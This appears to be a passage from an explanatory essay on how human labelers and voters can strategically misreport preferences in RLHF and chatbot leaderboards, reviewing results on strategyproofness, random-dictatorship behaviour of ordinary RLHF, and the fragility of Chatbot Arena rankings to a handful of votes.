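*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want the final policy to suit their own preferences. Each labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's scores on several features. Labelers choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, but they may answer as if their weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

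They tested two recent methods for labelers with diverse preferences, and neither is strategyproof. One maximises the labelers' average reward, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. Their example for the first method scores responses on two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Response A scores 1/2 on both, while response B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Labeler 1 values only brevity and labeler 2 values only warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 3/4. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so B wins and labeler 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

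A single strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose there are 101 labelers and three features, and the squares of each labeler's weights can add up to at most 1. One hundred labelers put a weight of 0.01 on feature 1 only, and the last puts a weight of 1 on feature 2 only. Response A scores almost 1 on feature 1 and zero on the others. Response B scores zero on feature 1, 0.01 on feature 2, and slightly more on feature 3, which nobody values, than A scores on feature 1. If the last labeler instead reports a weight of 1 on feature 3 only, B narrowly wins on total reported reward. The true total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01. Lowering B's score on feature 2 brings the loss closer to the entire possible reward.

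This example works only if the 100 people's combined preference is no stronger than the strongest preference one person can report. If each of them cared twice as much about feature 1, no single report within the limit would make B win. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one labeler can ruin the result in the worst case, but they don't prove that this is usually possible.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

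Requiring a method to be strategyproof can also lower the total reward it achieves for labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with n labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/n of the best possible total in the worst case. They treat responses to a single prompt as the alternatives in an election, so a strategyproof method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

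To see why a dictatorship does so badly, suppose each labeler's favourite response is worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less, and the others almost nothing. Labeler 1's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and everyone else's favourite is labeler 1's second choice. A rule that always follows labeler 1 gets a total reward of about 1, when nearly n is possible. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem, because the labelers may all have different favourites but share a second choice. The proof uses the original theorem, not a quantitative version, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

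Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that policies can set the average level of each feature anywhere within a range, independently of the other features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights from their own labels and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome, given the uncertainty in the estimates.

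If the estimates were exact, the best policy would push each feature to the top of its range when its median weight is positive and to the bottom when it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is a separate majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less", so nobody gains by lying. Overstating a positive weight has no effect because only its sign counts.

With a limited number of labels, errors in the estimates can make lying profitable again, but only slightly. Suppose there are d features and each labeler judges m pairs. Apart from a constant and logarithmic factors, a labeler gains at most

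κ√(d/m)

by misreporting, with high probability. The number κ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some feature that a policy could change. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, so the formula doesn't provide a usable number for a real chatbot.

When labelers are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

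√(d/n) + nκ*√(d/m),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Because of the factor n in the second term, having ten times as many labelers requires a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term from growing. The factor remains even if all the labelers have identical preferences.

These guarantees depend on two assumptions. The first is that features are independent. Real features are unlikely to be fully independent, since a response can hardly be both as short and as detailed as possible, and without independence the 1/n limit may apply again. The second is that the median weight is close to the average weight when there are many labelers. This holds if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If two thirds of labelers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and one third give it −1, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.27.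 The method then raises a feature that does more harm than good, however many labelers there are.

### When ordinary training is a fair vote

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF, which pools all labels without tracking who gave them. The result also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, and it further requires that the trained model face the same mix of pairwise choices after deployment as the labelers did in training.

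Under these assumptions, fitting the reward model gives its choices the same average effect on each feature as the labelers' choices. Everyone's expected reward is therefore the same as if the system picked a random labeler for each question and followed that person's answer. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, lying can only raise the chance of the response they like less. In this deterministic limit, RLHF becomes a strategyproof vote on each question. If each labeler's share of the labels is also the same on every question, RLHF is a random dictatorship, in which each labeler's chance of deciding is fixed in advance.

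The lie about the three colours doesn't contradict this, because it worked only through the chatbot always giving the colour with the highest reward. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model instead chooses between two options at a time, with probabilities that depend on the rewards. If the three pairs are equally common, a blue supporter who falsely puts green above red gains in choices between blue and red but loses more in the other two pairs.

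A labeler can again gain by lying when labels are noisy. Suppose the difference in reward between two responses is 1, so that an honest labeler picks the better one 73% of the time. If one of 100 equally weighted labelers always picks it instead, that response's chance of being the answer rises by 0.27 percentage points. This is lying if the 73% reflects a mild preference, which the labeler then overstates, but if the other 27% of choices are mistakes, the labeler is only being more careful.

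Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the difference between noisy RLHF and the deterministic limit. Each labeler's contribution is at most proportional to e^(−x), where x is that labeler's smallest difference in reward on any question, in units of the noise. This factor is 0.007 for x = 5 but 0.90 for x = 0.1, so a single question on which labelers are nearly indifferent makes the bound weak.

These results are compatible because labelers can misreport different things in each setting. Kleine Buening and colleagues attack methods that estimate how strongly people feel and pick the policy with the highest combined reward. Under those methods, labelers can gain by exaggerating. In the deterministic limit, a label records only which response someone prefers. The median method also ignores strength of preference if its estimates are exact, since it settles each feature by majority vote.

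Ignoring how strongly people feel can let a lukewarm majority override a minority that cares a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship loses almost all of the possible benefit in the worst case. On real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, it lost only a limited fraction. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot dataset fared worse than if the model had chosen at random.

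### Two votes out of 57,477

AI leaderboards publish a single ranking, so a small change in the votes can visibly alter it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a loss with a predicted chance of 5% lowers a model's score about twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

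The last column of the table compares the number of removed votes with √n, the scale of chance fluctuations in the B/√n law.

| Data | Votes or games (n) | Removed to change the leader | Share | Removed ÷ √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 0.05 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 0.16 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 0.18 |
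| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 1.59 |

The search can miss smaller sets, so some leaders may be even easier to unseat. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was the most robust of the leaderboards in the table.

Under impartial culture, the law gives two voters a chance of order 2/√57,477, or about 1%, of being able to change the winner. The lead on Chatbot Arena was small even by the standard of random votes. It was also the smallest in percentage terms among the seven AI datasets that Huang and colleagues tested, so it isn't typical of leaderboards. The comparison with the law is only rough, because removing a vote differs from changing one, and most leaderboard votes don't involve either of the top two models.

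A near-tie at the top explains much of the fragility. When Huang and colleagues removed every comparison involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two, and it took 63 after they also removed the models in third to fifth place. Even 63 is only about a quarter of √57,477, so several models were close to the top.

The √n law applies when the leading alternatives are equally popular on average. If people even slightly prefer one model to another, the number of false votes needed to overturn its lead grows in proportion to n rather than √n. More votes therefore protect a leaderboard much more when the top models differ in quality than when they are almost equally good, as a developer's two latest versions might be.

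People can also exploit such closeness by casting deliberately false votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found in simulations that adding hundreds of false votes to about 1.7 million real ones could raise a model's ranking. The square root of 1.7 million is about 1,300, so one would expect a number of votes on this scale to be enough when models are closely matched.

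Deleting votes at random affects a leaderboard much less than deleting the most influential ones. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top-ranked model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, it never changed. Random deletions remove votes for and against a model in similar proportions, so most of their effects cancel out.

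LMArena also publishes rankings that allow for sampling error, in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. Even in these rankings, removing 29 votes from the Chatbot Arena data changed which models were in first place. A swap between two nearly equal models hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but a developer may gain a lot of publicity from first place.

### Do labelers lie on purpose?

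No published study appears to measure how often real labelers deliberately misreport their preferences. The examples and theorems show only what labelers could gain by doing so, and the leaderboard tests measure only how much a few votes can change.

Labels can be unreliable without any intent to deceive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, for 18.6% of prompts, excluding highly inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, labelers failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences. Someone who can't reliably recognise their own choice may give a wrong label by mistake, so we can't infer the number of strategic labels from the number of wrong ones.

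*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says labelers may be "inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated", and describes payment schemes that reward honest answers even when nobody knows the right one. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Employers can test hired labelers with questions that have known answers, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers such tests infeasible for ordinary, anonymous users.

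To help separate lies from mistakes, researchers could ask people to judge the same responses, telling a randomly chosen group that their answers will train a chatbot they care about and telling the rest that their answers will have no effect. A systematic difference between the groups would be evidence of strategic reporting.
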